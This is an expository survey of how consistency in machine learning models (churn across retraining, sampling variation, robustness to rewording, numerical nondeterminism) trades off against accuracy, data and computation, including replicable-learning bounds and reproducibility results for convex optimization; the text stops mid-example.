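# Trade-offs Between Consistent Behaviour and Performance in AI Models

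## What consistency means and how it could cost performance

A machine learning model is consistent if it behaves the same way when something that should not matter changes. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Image classifiers label photographs, credit models sort loan applicants, and language models answer questions. Performance is how well a model does its task by some stated measure, such as accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Most people who use models want both consistency and performance. A bank, for example, wants few bad loans, and it also wants an applicant approved by its model in March to get the same answer in April if nothing about the applicant has changed.

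Whether consistency trades off against performance depends on the type of consistency, and researchers have no common vocabulary for these types. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research since 2019, found no agreed definition and several narrow ones that contradict each other. Readers can learn little from a claim about consistency unless they know what changed.

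### Four things that can change

Retraining replaces the model itself. Developers retrain when new data arrives, but even on the same data, two training runs rarely produce the same network, because training starts from random internal values and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing the seed usually produces a different model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose updated model is more accurate on average but refuses people the old model would have approved.

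Repeated sampling does not change the trained model. Given a question, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, draws one at random, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable piece, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

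Stability under altered inputs is a separate property. In an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan" should get the same service. The paper uses "consistency" only for reruns of an identical task and calls stability under rewording "robustness". Others use one word for both. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) applies a single "consistency rate" to reworded prompts, reordered multiple-choice options and changes of sampling seed, though it tests each separately.

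The last change is invisible to most users. Computers store numbers to a limited count of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Even at temperature zero, a much smaller discrepancy inside a language model can change which of two almost equally probable words it picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al.,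 2025) traces similar divergences to the number of digits that the hardware keeps.

These changes overlap in practice. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, retrained image classifiers on graphics processors with the same seed and data order, and rounding alone produced different networks.

### What the price could consist of

The most obvious drawback of consistency is lower accuracy. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for training a model's replacement that makes this trade-off adjustable. Where the old model was right, the new one learns from a weighted mixture of the true label and the old model's prediction. Putting more weight on the old prediction keeps the two models more similar, but makes the new model less responsive to changes that would have been improvements.

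Consistency can also increase the amount of training data a learner needs, as replicability usually does. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines a learner as replicable if two runs on fresh samples, with the same random string, return the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ.

Consistency can also take more computing time. Keeping the order of additions fixed at every batch size may leave parts of the processor idle when few requests come in. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks makes the results more consistent, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues note, but each prediction then takes the memory and computation of several networks.

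Consistency can also reduce coverage, the share of hard problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. A model that always gives its most likely answer will miss a correct answer that it would produce only rarely. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that low temperatures suit a user who takes a single attempt, and higher ones a user who takes a hundred and keeps whatever works. Coverage is most useful where answers are easy to check, as with code that comes with automatic tests. It does not help a patient who asks a medical chatbot one question and receives one answer.

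Making a model more consistent can improve one aspect of performance while worsening another. Averaging several networks, for example, can improve both accuracy and consistency but multiplies the computation required. Any claim about the size of the trade-off, including a claim that there is none, therefore needs to state what is being measured.

### Churn, and why accuracy does not settle it

For retraining, the standard measure is churn, the share of test examples on which two trained models give different answers. Two accurate models need not have low churn, as Cormier and colleagues show with a pair of classifiers, A at 90% accuracy and B at 91%.

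If model A gets 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong and model B gets 90 wrong, churn between them can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. It is lowest when A also gets all 90 of B's error cases wrong and both give the same wrong answer on each. The models then differ only on the 10 cases that A gets wrong and B gets right. Churn is highest when there is no case that both models get wrong. They then differ on all 190 cases that either model gets wrong.

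With only two possible answers, as in a decision to lend or refuse, one formula covers everything in between:

churn = (A's error rate) + (B's error rate) − 2 × (share of cases that both get wrong)

The overlap, meaning the share that both models get wrong, can be anywhere from zero to 9%. Churn is 19% if the overlap is zero and 1% if it is 9%. If the errors were independent, the overlap would be 0.9% and churn would be 17.2%, close to the worst case.

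Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that churn never exceeds the sum of the two models' error rates, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. This limit holds for any number of possible answers. Two perfect models would therefore have no churn. Below the limit, accuracy determines very little about churn. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate can agree on every case or disagree on a fifth of them.

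The gap matters to developers as well as to loan applicants. To confirm that B is better, a team has to check cases on which the models differ. Cormier and colleagues calculate that 10 such cases are enough when churn is 1%, because B is right on all of them. At 19% churn the team needs almost 1,000, because B is right on barely more than half.

Computing churn doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it compares answers only with each other. *Wisdom of the Ensemble* (2020) adds a stricter measure, "correct-consistency", which counts only agreement on correct answers. For A and B, it would be 90% at best and 81% at worst.

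### Measures for repeated attempts

Researchers use three related scores when a model can try the same problem several times. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark score averages these values over problems.

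An average pass@1 doesn't show how consistently a model solves each problem. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Over four attempts, the first model has a pass@4 of about 94% and a pass^4 of about 6%, while the second scores 50% on both. Pass^k therefore can't be calculated by raising the average pass@1 to the power k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this gives too low a figure when problems differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as revealing solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce every time.

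Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over its possible outputs. It is zero when one output has all the probability, one bit when two outputs are equally likely and two bits when four are. Low entropy makes repeated samples from one trained model agree, but it does not guarantee that a retrained copy would prefer the same output.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives answers with 80% confidence.

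### The frontier

Suppose every available system is plotted on a graph of consistency against performance. A system is on the trade-off frontier if no other system is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. A better method can improve both measures for a system below the frontier, but a system on the frontier can improve on one only by getting worse on the other.

What counts as "available" depends on the amount of data, the computing budget and the known methods, so a frontier moves when any of these changes. It also depends on which quantities are plotted. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduced churn and, in some of their experiments, also raised accuracy, so ordinary training in those experiments was below the frontier for low churn and accuracy. But their method trains several networks side by side, so the improvement looks like a trade-off when computing time is added as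 a third axis.

### Three different claims

"Consistency costs performance" can mean that no method, known or unknown, could avoid the loss. Only a proof can establish such a bound, since repeated failures by engineers don't rule out a method nobody has tried. The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, so a theorem about worst-case data may have little bearing on photographs or loan files.

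More often, the evidence concerns only one method. Cormier and colleagues' method loses accuracy when its adjustable setting is turned far enough, but a different technique might reach the same churn without that loss. A single example of such a technique would show that the loss was avoidable.

A third kind of evidence comes from comparing existing models. Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine openly available language models and found that the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent. This does not refute any bound, because better data and larger training budgets could raise both scores from one model to the next while the developers of each model still faced a trade-off at their own frontier. A negative correlation would not prove that a bound exists, either.

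Some apparent trade-offs result only from how accuracy is counted. In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, and counted a question as solved only if the model chose correctly in at least a set share of the versions. Raising that share can only lower measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, because a stricter rule never adds questions to the count. Plotting accuracy against the required share gives a curve that is useful for comparing two models, but every point on a curve describes the same model, so the curve does not show a model losing accuracy by becoming more consistent.

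### The model that always says B

A program that answers "B" to every four-option question is perfectly consistent. Retraining it causes no churn, and repeated sampling, rewording and rounding never change its answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it scores 25%, the same as guessing. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) uses constant predictors like this one to set the minimum performance that any serious model should achieve.

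Several published measures would give this program a perfect score. Nalbandyan and colleagues' consistency rate ignores correctness by design, as does the score that Rabanser and colleagues use for consistent outcomes. That score is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, so it is 0 for a system that succeeds half the time and 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful predictions either. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point with a constant function.

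Consistency is still worth measuring. Nalbandyan and colleagues argue that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats the same mistakes is preferable, and that seems right at least where someone can learn to expect those mistakes. Without an accuracy requirement, though, a model can be perfectly consistent by always giving the same answer, which takes no training data and almost no computation. We therefore have to hold accuracy fixed when we measure what consistency requires. For instance, we can ask how many more examples a learner needs to return the same model every time and still be just as accurate.

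## Proofs about learning the same model from fresh data

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, turned this question into mathematics. Their motive was the replication crisis in science, where one team's findings often fail to reappear when another team collects new data. They treat a learning algorithm A as a procedure with two inputs, a sample S of training examples and a string r of random bits. Written out, the definition of replicability given earlier requires that, for every distribution the data could come from,

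Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same distribution, and ρ is the allowed probability that the two outputs differ. So the training data changes and the seed does not. A second team could check a published result without seeing the first team's data. It would collect its own sample, run the published algorithm with the published string, and expect to get the identical model. (The 2022 paper called the property "reproducibility". Its authors later switched to "replicability" to match standard usage in computing.)

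This requirement is strict because the two models must be exactly equal, the guarantee must hold for every distribution, and the two runs share no data.

### Why the two runs share a random string

If r isn't shared, even estimating how often a coin lands heads becomes impossible. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Suppose an algorithm flips a coin m times and, for each possible bias, has a usual estimate that it returns at least two-thirds of the time. Now suppose it is run on a series of coins, from one that nearly always lands tails to one that nearly always lands heads, whose biases rise in steps of 1/(10m). Switching from one coin to the next changes the probability of any result by at most 10 percentage points, so one coin's usual estimate must come up more than 56% of the time for its neighbour too. The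 neighbour's own usual estimate comes up at least 66% of the time. If the two estimates were different, their probabilities would add up to more than 100%, so they must be the same. Every coin in the series therefore has the same usual estimate, which can't be accurate for both the first coin and the last.

A shared string avoids this problem because the point where the estimate jumps from one value to the next can vary with the string. For every string, two runs still often disagree on some coins, but each coin causes frequent disagreement for at most a small share of strings.

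Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, show how much difference sharing a random string between runs can make. One task is to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no labelling of 100 points. If the runs use separate randomness, no algorithm that can reach any desired accuracy on this task can also guarantee that its most common output appears more than 1% of the time. If two runs share a string, they can produce the same output 99% of the time. Trivial cases aside, a replicable algorithm therefore has to be randomised, because a deterministic one has no string to share.

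Teams that can't share a string can settle for a short list of acceptable outputs. For one coin, two outputs are enough, because a team can estimate the bias to within half the permitted error and then round to the nearest multiple of the permitted error. For N coins, the shortest possible list has N + 1 entries. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a list this short, estimating every bias to within τ takes about N²/τ² flips in total, compared with N/τ² when the list can be any length. For ten coins, a list of 11 therefore requires about ten times the usual number of flips, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Longer lists require fewer flips, and a list of 2^N entries (1,024 for ten coins) requires no extra flips.

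Even with a shared string, ρ generally can't be zero. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves this for a method of attaching error ranges to predictions. Only procedures that ignore the data, like the program that always outputs B, are certain to agree.

### The price for one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads either at least 55% of the time or at most 45% of the time, and an algorithm has to find out which. In general, the probability of heads is either at least 1/2 + τ or at most 1/2 − τ, and here τ is 0.05. The ordinary method is to flip the coin about 1/τ² times, which is 400 if we ignore constant factors, and check whether most flips are heads. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that a replicable algorithm needs about 1/(τ²ρ²) flips, where ρ is how often two runs may disagree. If ρ is 0.1, that is 40,000 flips.

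The algorithm that achieves this first estimates the share of heads much more precisely than the task needs. It then divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, using the shared string to place the boundaries, and rounds its estimate to the midpoint of its interval. If that midpoint is at least one half, it answers that the coin favours heads.

In the example, the intervals are about 0.09 wide and each estimate must be within about 0.0045 of the true bias. The estimates from two runs are then at most 0.009 apart, so a randomly placed cut falls between them with probability at most 0.009/0.09, or 10%. If no cut falls between them, both runs return exactly the same number. Rounding moves an estimate by at most 0.045, so the total error stays within 0.05. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times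 as many flips.

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because replicability has to hold for every distribution. That includes coins with a bias between 0.45 and 0.55, for which the task accepts either answer but two runs must still give the same one.

With the random string fixed, the probability that the algorithm answers "heads" goes from below a quarter to above three-quarters as the true bias rises from 0.45 to 0.55. This probability changes gradually, because a small change in bias barely changes the distribution of m flips. It therefore stays between one-third and two-thirds over a range of biases about 1/√m wide, and for any coin in that range, two runs disagree more than four times in nine. With 400 flips, the range is about 0.05 wide, half the gap between the two cases. Shrinking it to a fraction ρ of the gap requires √m to be about 1/(τρ), so m must be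 about 1/(τ²ρ²).

The coins that the task is about don't need these extra flips. If the in-between coins never occurred, two runs could disagree only when one of them was wrong, and about log(1/ρ)/τ² flips would make that rare enough. The factor of 1/ρ² comes from requiring the runs to agree even on cases where either answer would do, such as a borderline loan applicant.

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics*, show that the average number of flips can grow with 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ², which makes it about 4,000 in the example. Most strings put the cut well away from the coin's true bias, so a run can stop early, once its estimate is clearly on one side. A run needs all 40,000 flips only if the string puts the cut very close to the bias.

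Hopkins and colleagues also determined how the number of flips grows with the number of coins. If the algorithm fixes the number of flips for each coin in advance, N coins take about N²/(τ²ρ²) flips in total. The intervals of the one-coin algorithm become tiles in N-dimensional space, and two runs disagree when a border between tiles separates their estimates. A good set of tiles therefore has little border for its volume. Cubes are easy to compute with but have a lot of border, and rounding to them takes about N³ flips. Rounder tiles reduce this to N², which is the best possible, but every known way of using them takes computing time that grows exponentially with N. An algorithm that can choose which coin to flip next based on earlier results avoids the exponential time without needing more flips than the rounder tiles do.

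### A cutoff on a line

Some tasks can't be learned replicably from any amount of data. One example is learning a threshold rule when the inputs can be any real numbers. A threshold rule labels every number above some cutoff "yes" and the rest "no", like a lender that approves every credit score over a certain level. Without the replicability requirement, learning one is easy. The learner picks any cutoff between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in its sample, and about 1/α examples bring the error rate down to α.

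The random grid doesn't help here. The algorithm for a coin sets the width of its intervals by how far apart two biases must be to matter, which is fixed in advance. On the line, all the data may sit within a millionth of a unit or be spread over billions, and an interval width that suits one distribution is useless for another. The algorithm could use the sample to choose the width, but then the two runs would have to agree on the width as well.

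The proof uses differential privacy, a standard for analysing personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one person's record barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any replicable algorithm into a private one. The private algorithm runs the replicable one several times, using the same random string but separate samples, and most of the runs will return the same model. Each person's record is in only one sample, so it can change the result of at most one run, and a standard private voting procedure can then select the most common model. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) had already proved that no private algorithm can learn thresholds over an infinite set of numbers. No replicable algorithm can learn them either, because it could be turned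 into a private one.

The Littlestone dimension in that title measures how hard a set of rules is to learn in a guessing game. An opponent presents inputs one at a time, the learner guesses each label, and the opponent announces the correct one. The opponent can choose the labels during the game, as long as at least one rule fits all of them. The dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force the learner to make. Ordinary learning depends instead on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.

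For thresholds, these two measures differ greatly. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold can label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no". But the opponent in the guessing game can force many mistakes with a kind of binary search, always asking about a point near the middle of the cutoffs that are still possible. Whatever the learner guesses, the opponent calls it wrong, and about half of the cutoffs remain possible. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) proves that on 1,023 points this forces exactly 10 mistakes. On an infinite line, the number of mistakes has no limit. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that the Littlestone dimension determines whether replicable learning is possible.

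Computers can represent only finitely many numbers. A credit score stored in 64 bits has at most 2^64 values, so the Littlestone dimension is about 64. For real software, learning the same model from fresh data is therefore possible, but it requires more data.

Private algorithms can also be made replicable, but this can take much more data. Bun and colleagues show that for a private algorithm with finitely many possible outputs, a sample of roughly the square of the original size is enough. Some tasks require this increase. Suppose a survey has to estimate what share of a population has each of N traits, all to a fixed accuracy. It needs about log N people if there are no other requirements, √N if the result must be private, and N if it must be replicable. For a million traits, that is about 14, 1,000 and a million people, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

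Computing time can be a bigger obstacle than data. Bun and colleagues give an example using a type of encryption in which anyone can scramble an encrypted bit into a new, random-looking encryption of the same bit. The task is to take many encryptions of one unknown bit and output any encryption of it. A private algorithm can do this easily by picking one encryption from the sample and scrambling it. But a fast replicable algorithm would nearly always output one particular encryption for 0 and another for 1. Anyone could then decrypt a secret bit by scrambling it many times, running the algorithm on the results and seeing which encryption came out. So if the encryption is secure, no fast replicable algorithm for the task exists.

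### Finite sets of rules

Most of the recent progress concerns learners that choose from a finite set of M rules, one of which fits the data perfectly. A learner that doesn't have to be replicable needs about (log M)/α examples to find a rule with an error rate of at most α. Bun and colleagues had a replicable method, but the number of examples it needed grew with the square of log M, and nobody knew whether the square was necessary.

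In February 2026 Larsen and colleagues proved that learning some sets of M rules requires at least about (log M)^(3/2)/α examples. Their difficult case works like a row of dials. Each rule labels half of the positions around each dial "yes", and the rules differ in where that half begins. Turning each dial by at most one notch changes so few labels that a small sample usually doesn't show the change, so the algorithm's usual output has to be the same for most pairs of neighbouring rules. As with the line of coins, the same output then carries over from one neighbour to the next. If the sample is too small, two rules end up with the same output even though they are too different for it to be accurate for both.

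Larsen and colleagues also found an algorithm for this case that needs only slightly more data than their lower bound, and the amount it needs grows with 1/ρ. They cautiously conjectured that 1/ρ might be enough in general, and were undecided whether the right power of log M was 3/2 or 2.

Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, answered both questions in October. The answer depends on whether the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, meaning how often each kind of input occurs, before it sees any labels. Leaving aside constants and a term for the permitted chance of failure, the numbers of examples needed for the hardest sets of M rules are:

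- ordinary learning: (log M)/α
- replicable learning, input distribution known: (log M)^(3/2)/(αρ)
- replicable learning, input distribution unknown: (log M)²/(αρ²)

The last of these is exact up to a constant when the error and failure limits are small, and it refutes the 1/ρ conjecture. Zhang shows that neither exponent in the middle case can be lowered in general. If a developer squares the number of candidate rules, log M doubles. Ordinary learning then needs twice as much data, replicable learning with a known distribution about 2.8 times as much, and replicable learning with an unknown distribution four times as much. Halving ρ doubles the data needed for replicable learning if the distribution is known and quadruples it if it isn't.

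Zhang's algorithm for the unknown case uses the shared string to give every rule a random score. It then counts each rule's errors on the sample, raises the scores of rules with more errors by a larger amount, and excludes any rule with too many. It selects the remaining rule with the lowest score. Two fresh samples produce similar error counts and therefore similar score increases, so the algorithm usually selects the same rule from both.

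The lower bound relies on distributions that put most of their probability on one uninformative point and spread the rest over many rare ones. In Zhang's construction, the correct label of a rare point flips exactly when its probability passes through zero. Two distributions on either side of the flip produce almost identical samples, although their correct rules differ. An algorithm could plan for this if it knew how often each point occurred, but an algorithm that has to work for every distribution doesn't know that.

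### What each assumption contributes

Zhang's definition requires the two models to agree on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Few users would think that worth the extra data. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) proposes three weaker requirements and works out how much data each one saves. It mostly considers the harder case where no rule fits the data perfectly and the learner has to get within α of the best available error rate. In that case, ordinary learning takes about d/α² examples for rules with VC dimension d. Bun and colleagues proved that strict replicability takes at least about d² examples. For thresholds on the line, strict replicability is impossible.

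Pointwise replicability requires that, for any fixed applicant, two models trained on fresh data with the same string give the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ. Every such pair of models may still disagree about some other applicant. To achieve pointwise replicability, a developer can train about 1/ρ² models on separate samples and have them vote. With 100 models, the share voting yes on a given applicant typically varies by no more than a few percentage points from one set of models to another. The shared string sets a random cutoff for turning that share into a yes or a no, so two sets give different answers only when the cutoff falls between their shares, which rarely happens. This method combines the random grid from the coin problem with the averaging that already reduces churn in neural networks. Simple random cutoffs can make the final model less accurate, so the algorithms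 in the proofs add corrections.

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye's method needed extra samples, and many of them when α was small. They asked whether these were necessary, and Zhang (2026) showed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* that they are not. For finite or countable sets of inputs, the exact number of samples needed is d/(ρ²α²), plus a term that depends on the permitted chance of failure but not on ρ.

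Approximate replicability requires that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the two models differ on at most a share γ of the inputs that actually occur, which limits churn. Under this requirement, thresholds on the line are learnable again, with about 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²) examples. For a fixed ρ, the number of examples needed grows with d just as it does in ordinary learning. When some rule fits perfectly, it also grows with 1/α in the same way.

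Learning the same model therefore takes nearly the ordinary amount of data, but only for a fixed ρ. The known methods still need about 1/ρ² times as much data, and when no rule fits perfectly, a matching lower bound shows that a factor of this kind is unavoidable if ρ and γ are both small. If a perfect rule exists, agreement on most inputs requires no extra data, because two models that each have an error rate of at most α can differ on at most 2α of the inputs. The definition doesn't let a learner rely on this, because the guarantee must also cover data that no rule fits perfectly.

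Semi-replicability again requires the two runs to produce exactly the same model, but lets them share some unlabelled examples. For example, a lender and its auditor might use the same file of past applications while each collects its own repayment records. About d/α shared examples are enough to make every class with a finite VC dimension learnable. Learning still takes about d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples, and no amount of shared unlabelled data reduces that number.

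The table gives the leading terms for a class with VC dimension 100 when α and ρ are both 0.1. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows means much.

| Requirement | Leading term | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | d/α² | 10,000 |
| Same answer on any one input | d/(ρ²α²) | 1 million |
| Same answers on most inputs | d/(ρ²α²) | 1 million |
| Identical models, with 1,000 shared unlabelled examples | d²/(ρ²α²) | 100 million |

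Most of the saving in this example comes from no longer requiring exact equality. I expect few lenders would mind, since an applicant cares about their own decision and a manager cares about how many decisions change in total.

None of the three relaxations removes the need for a shared string. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye prove that, for any class with VC dimension of at least 2, no accurate deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement on even half of the inputs 99% of the time. But the string can be short. Zhang shows that, for learning arbitrary labellings of a finite set of points, the number of shared bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points and of 1/ρ, plus a smaller term for the sample size.

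Replicability is also harder to achieve when one algorithm must work for every distribution. If the learner knows the input distribution, every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also replicably learnable, including thresholds. For some distributions, a standard learning method is replicable without any changes. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the task of finding a hidden set of bits from examples labelled by whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. The standard method solves a system of equations. If the inputs are uniformly random, enough examples leave only one solution, so two runs agree. Under other distributions, several solutions can remain, and two runs may return different ones.

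Favourable data can also reduce the number of labels needed. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (Hira, Kau and Sorrell, 2024) studies replicable algorithms that choose which examples to have labelled. When some rule fits perfectly and the nearly correct rules disagree with each other on only a few inputs, the number of labels these algorithms need grows with log(1/α) instead of 1/α. Algorithms that don't choose which examples are labelled do not get this reduction.

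### Why the bounds do not predict the cost for a neural network

A lower bound of this kind means only that every algorithm that uses too little data fails on at least one distribution. In the coin problem, all the extra data is needed because of coins near the dividing line. Much less data could be enough when few cases are borderline, but the theorems don't establish how many borderline cases a real data set has.

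The formulas also give unrealistically large numbers for large networks. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to 2^16,000,000 rules, which makes log M about 11 million. At an error rate of 1%, the formula for ordinary learning requires more than a billion examples. Bun and colleagues note that learning typically takes far fewer examples than such worst-case measures predict. If the ordinary formula is so far off for a network, multiplying it by log M/ρ² won't give a useful estimate of how many examples replicability would require.

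The upper bounds are no more useful as predictions, because nobody could run the algorithms behind them on a network. Zhang's race gives every rule its own finishing time and error count, which is impossible for 2^16,000,000 rules. Making each training step replicable doesn't solve this either, because small chances of disagreement add up, so k steps need a ρ about k times smaller at each one. Bun and colleagues calculate that, by the standard argument, the data then has to grow with k². For 10,000 steps, that would be a factor of 100 million. They leave open whether a better method exists.

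Kalavasis and colleagues compare the shared string to the random seed of a training run. Sharing a seed is easy, but a replicable algorithm uses its string to round nearby results to the same output. In ordinary training, the seed only fixes the random choices, and nothing rounds two slightly different networks to the same one. Even an algorithm designed for replicability can lose the benefit of a shared string. Impagliazzo and colleagues warn that if one step uses more random bits on one sample than on another, every later step reads from the wrong place in the string.

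Retraining in practice can also be easier than in the theory. A company that updates a model every month often reuses most of last month's data, whereas the theorems assume that the two runs use entirely separate samples. The definition fixes the seed and changes the data, but experiments on churn often do the reverse. Churn between seeds therefore can't confirm or refute these bounds.

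## Proofs about reaching the same solution despite computing errors

Two runs of a computation can end far apart even with the same data and seed. In an experiment from *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning* (2026), five such runs all differed, and with one setting the largest error was 139 times the smallest. Ahn, Jain and colleagues worked out how far apart small computing errors can drive two runs in *Reproducibility in Optimization* (2022). They call the property reproducibility, which, unlike replicability, concerns reruns on the same data.

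Training is a search for parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the loss as low as possible. The loss measures how wrong the model is on its training examples. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Ahn and colleagues consider three kinds of error. The two runs may start from slightly different parameters. Their gradients may contain random errors that average to zero, as happens when each step uses a random handful of examples. Or the gradients may contain errors that need not average to zero, which is how the paper models rounding.

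Let δ be the limit on the size of these errors, and suppose both runs must end with a loss within ε of the lowest possible. The deviation is the squared distance between the two final sets of parameters on the worst problem in a given class. For random errors, it is the average squared distance. The accuracy requirement rules out algorithms that return the same parameters for every problem.

All the problems in the paper are convex, meaning that the graph of the loss never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. A convex loss has no valleys other than the lowest one, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest value. Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, has a convex loss. A loss is smooth if its slope changes gradually, and non-smooth if it can have kinks, like the point of a V. It is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least a fixed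 amount in every direction, which gives it exactly one lowest point.

### How far apart two runs can end

The table gives the deviation after T steps, without constants. "Min" means the smaller of two values, and c is a positive constant.

| Type of convex problem | Random gradient errors | Other gradient errors | Different starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | δ²/(Tε²) | δ²/ε² | δ² |
| Smooth, strongly convex | min(δ²/T, ε) | min(δ², ε) | min(δ²e^(−cT), ε) |
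| Non-smooth | 1/(Tε²) | 1/(Tε²) + δ²/ε² | 1/(Tε²) + δ² |
| Non-smooth, strongly convex | min(1/T, ε) | min(1/T + δ², ε) | min(1/T, ε) |

Some form of gradient descent achieves each of these values, given enough steps to reach the required accuracy. Ahn and colleagues also prove that no first-order method can do better by more than a constant factor. A first-order method computes each new point from the starting point and the gradients obtained so far.

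The δ²/ε² for smooth problems comes from a long, gentle slope. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of about ε, and the method has to travel about one unit to become accurate enough. If every gradient also has an error of δ to one side, the method moves δ/ε sideways for each unit it moves forward. Changing the step size doesn't help, because it scales both movements equally. If the loss is the same at every sideways position, the gradient doesn't correct the drift. With δ at 0.0001 and ε at 0.01, the run ends about 0.01 off course. Reducing ε to 0.001 increases this to about 0.1, so guaranteeing ten times the accuracy allows runs to end ten times as far apart.

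Random errors partly cancel, so taking more and smaller steps brings the runs closer together. Halving the distance takes four times as many steps. For smooth problems, Ahn and colleagues prove that this fourfold increase applies to every algorithm, not only first-order ones, provided ε is small compared with δ². This includes algorithms with access to the whole loss function of each example they sample.

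Kinks make matters worse because the slope jumps at the point of a V, and the slightest error can determine which slope the method uses. That is why 1/(Tε²) doesn't contain δ. With ε at 0.01, a non-smooth problem usually takes about 1/ε², or 10,000, steps, and two runs of that length can end as far apart as the problem allows, up to a constant factor. Bringing them within 0.1 of each other takes about a million steps.

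Strong convexity limits how far apart computing errors can push two solutions, because every accurate solution has to lie near the single lowest point of the objective. If two runs on a smooth, strongly convex problem start from different points, the effect of that difference shrinks exponentially fast.

Ahn and colleagues concluded that there is a fundamental trade-off between computation and reproducibility, but their evidence was weaker for smooth problems than for non-smooth ones. On smooth problems, gradient descent achieves the best possible deviation but needs about 1/ε steps. Accelerated methods, which carry momentum over from earlier steps, need only about 1/√ε. If ε is 0.0001, that is 100 steps instead of 10,000. But momentum can also amplify small differences, and Attia and Koren had proved in 2021 that the gap between two accelerated runs can grow exponentially with the number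 of steps. Ahn and colleagues therefore conjectured, without proof, that the best reproducibility requires about 1/ε steps. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, describes a milder form of the problem with momentum. Under one common model of gradient error, the resulting loss in accuracy stays constant for gradient descent but grows in proportion to the number of steps for the accelerated method.

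### A small penalty removes most of the extra steps

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Guarantees for Algorithmic Reproducibility and Gradient Complexity in Convex Optimization*, found a way to combine the speed of accelerated methods with the reproducibility of gradient descent. A problem with two variables shows how it works. Let the loss be

f(x, y) = (y − 1)²

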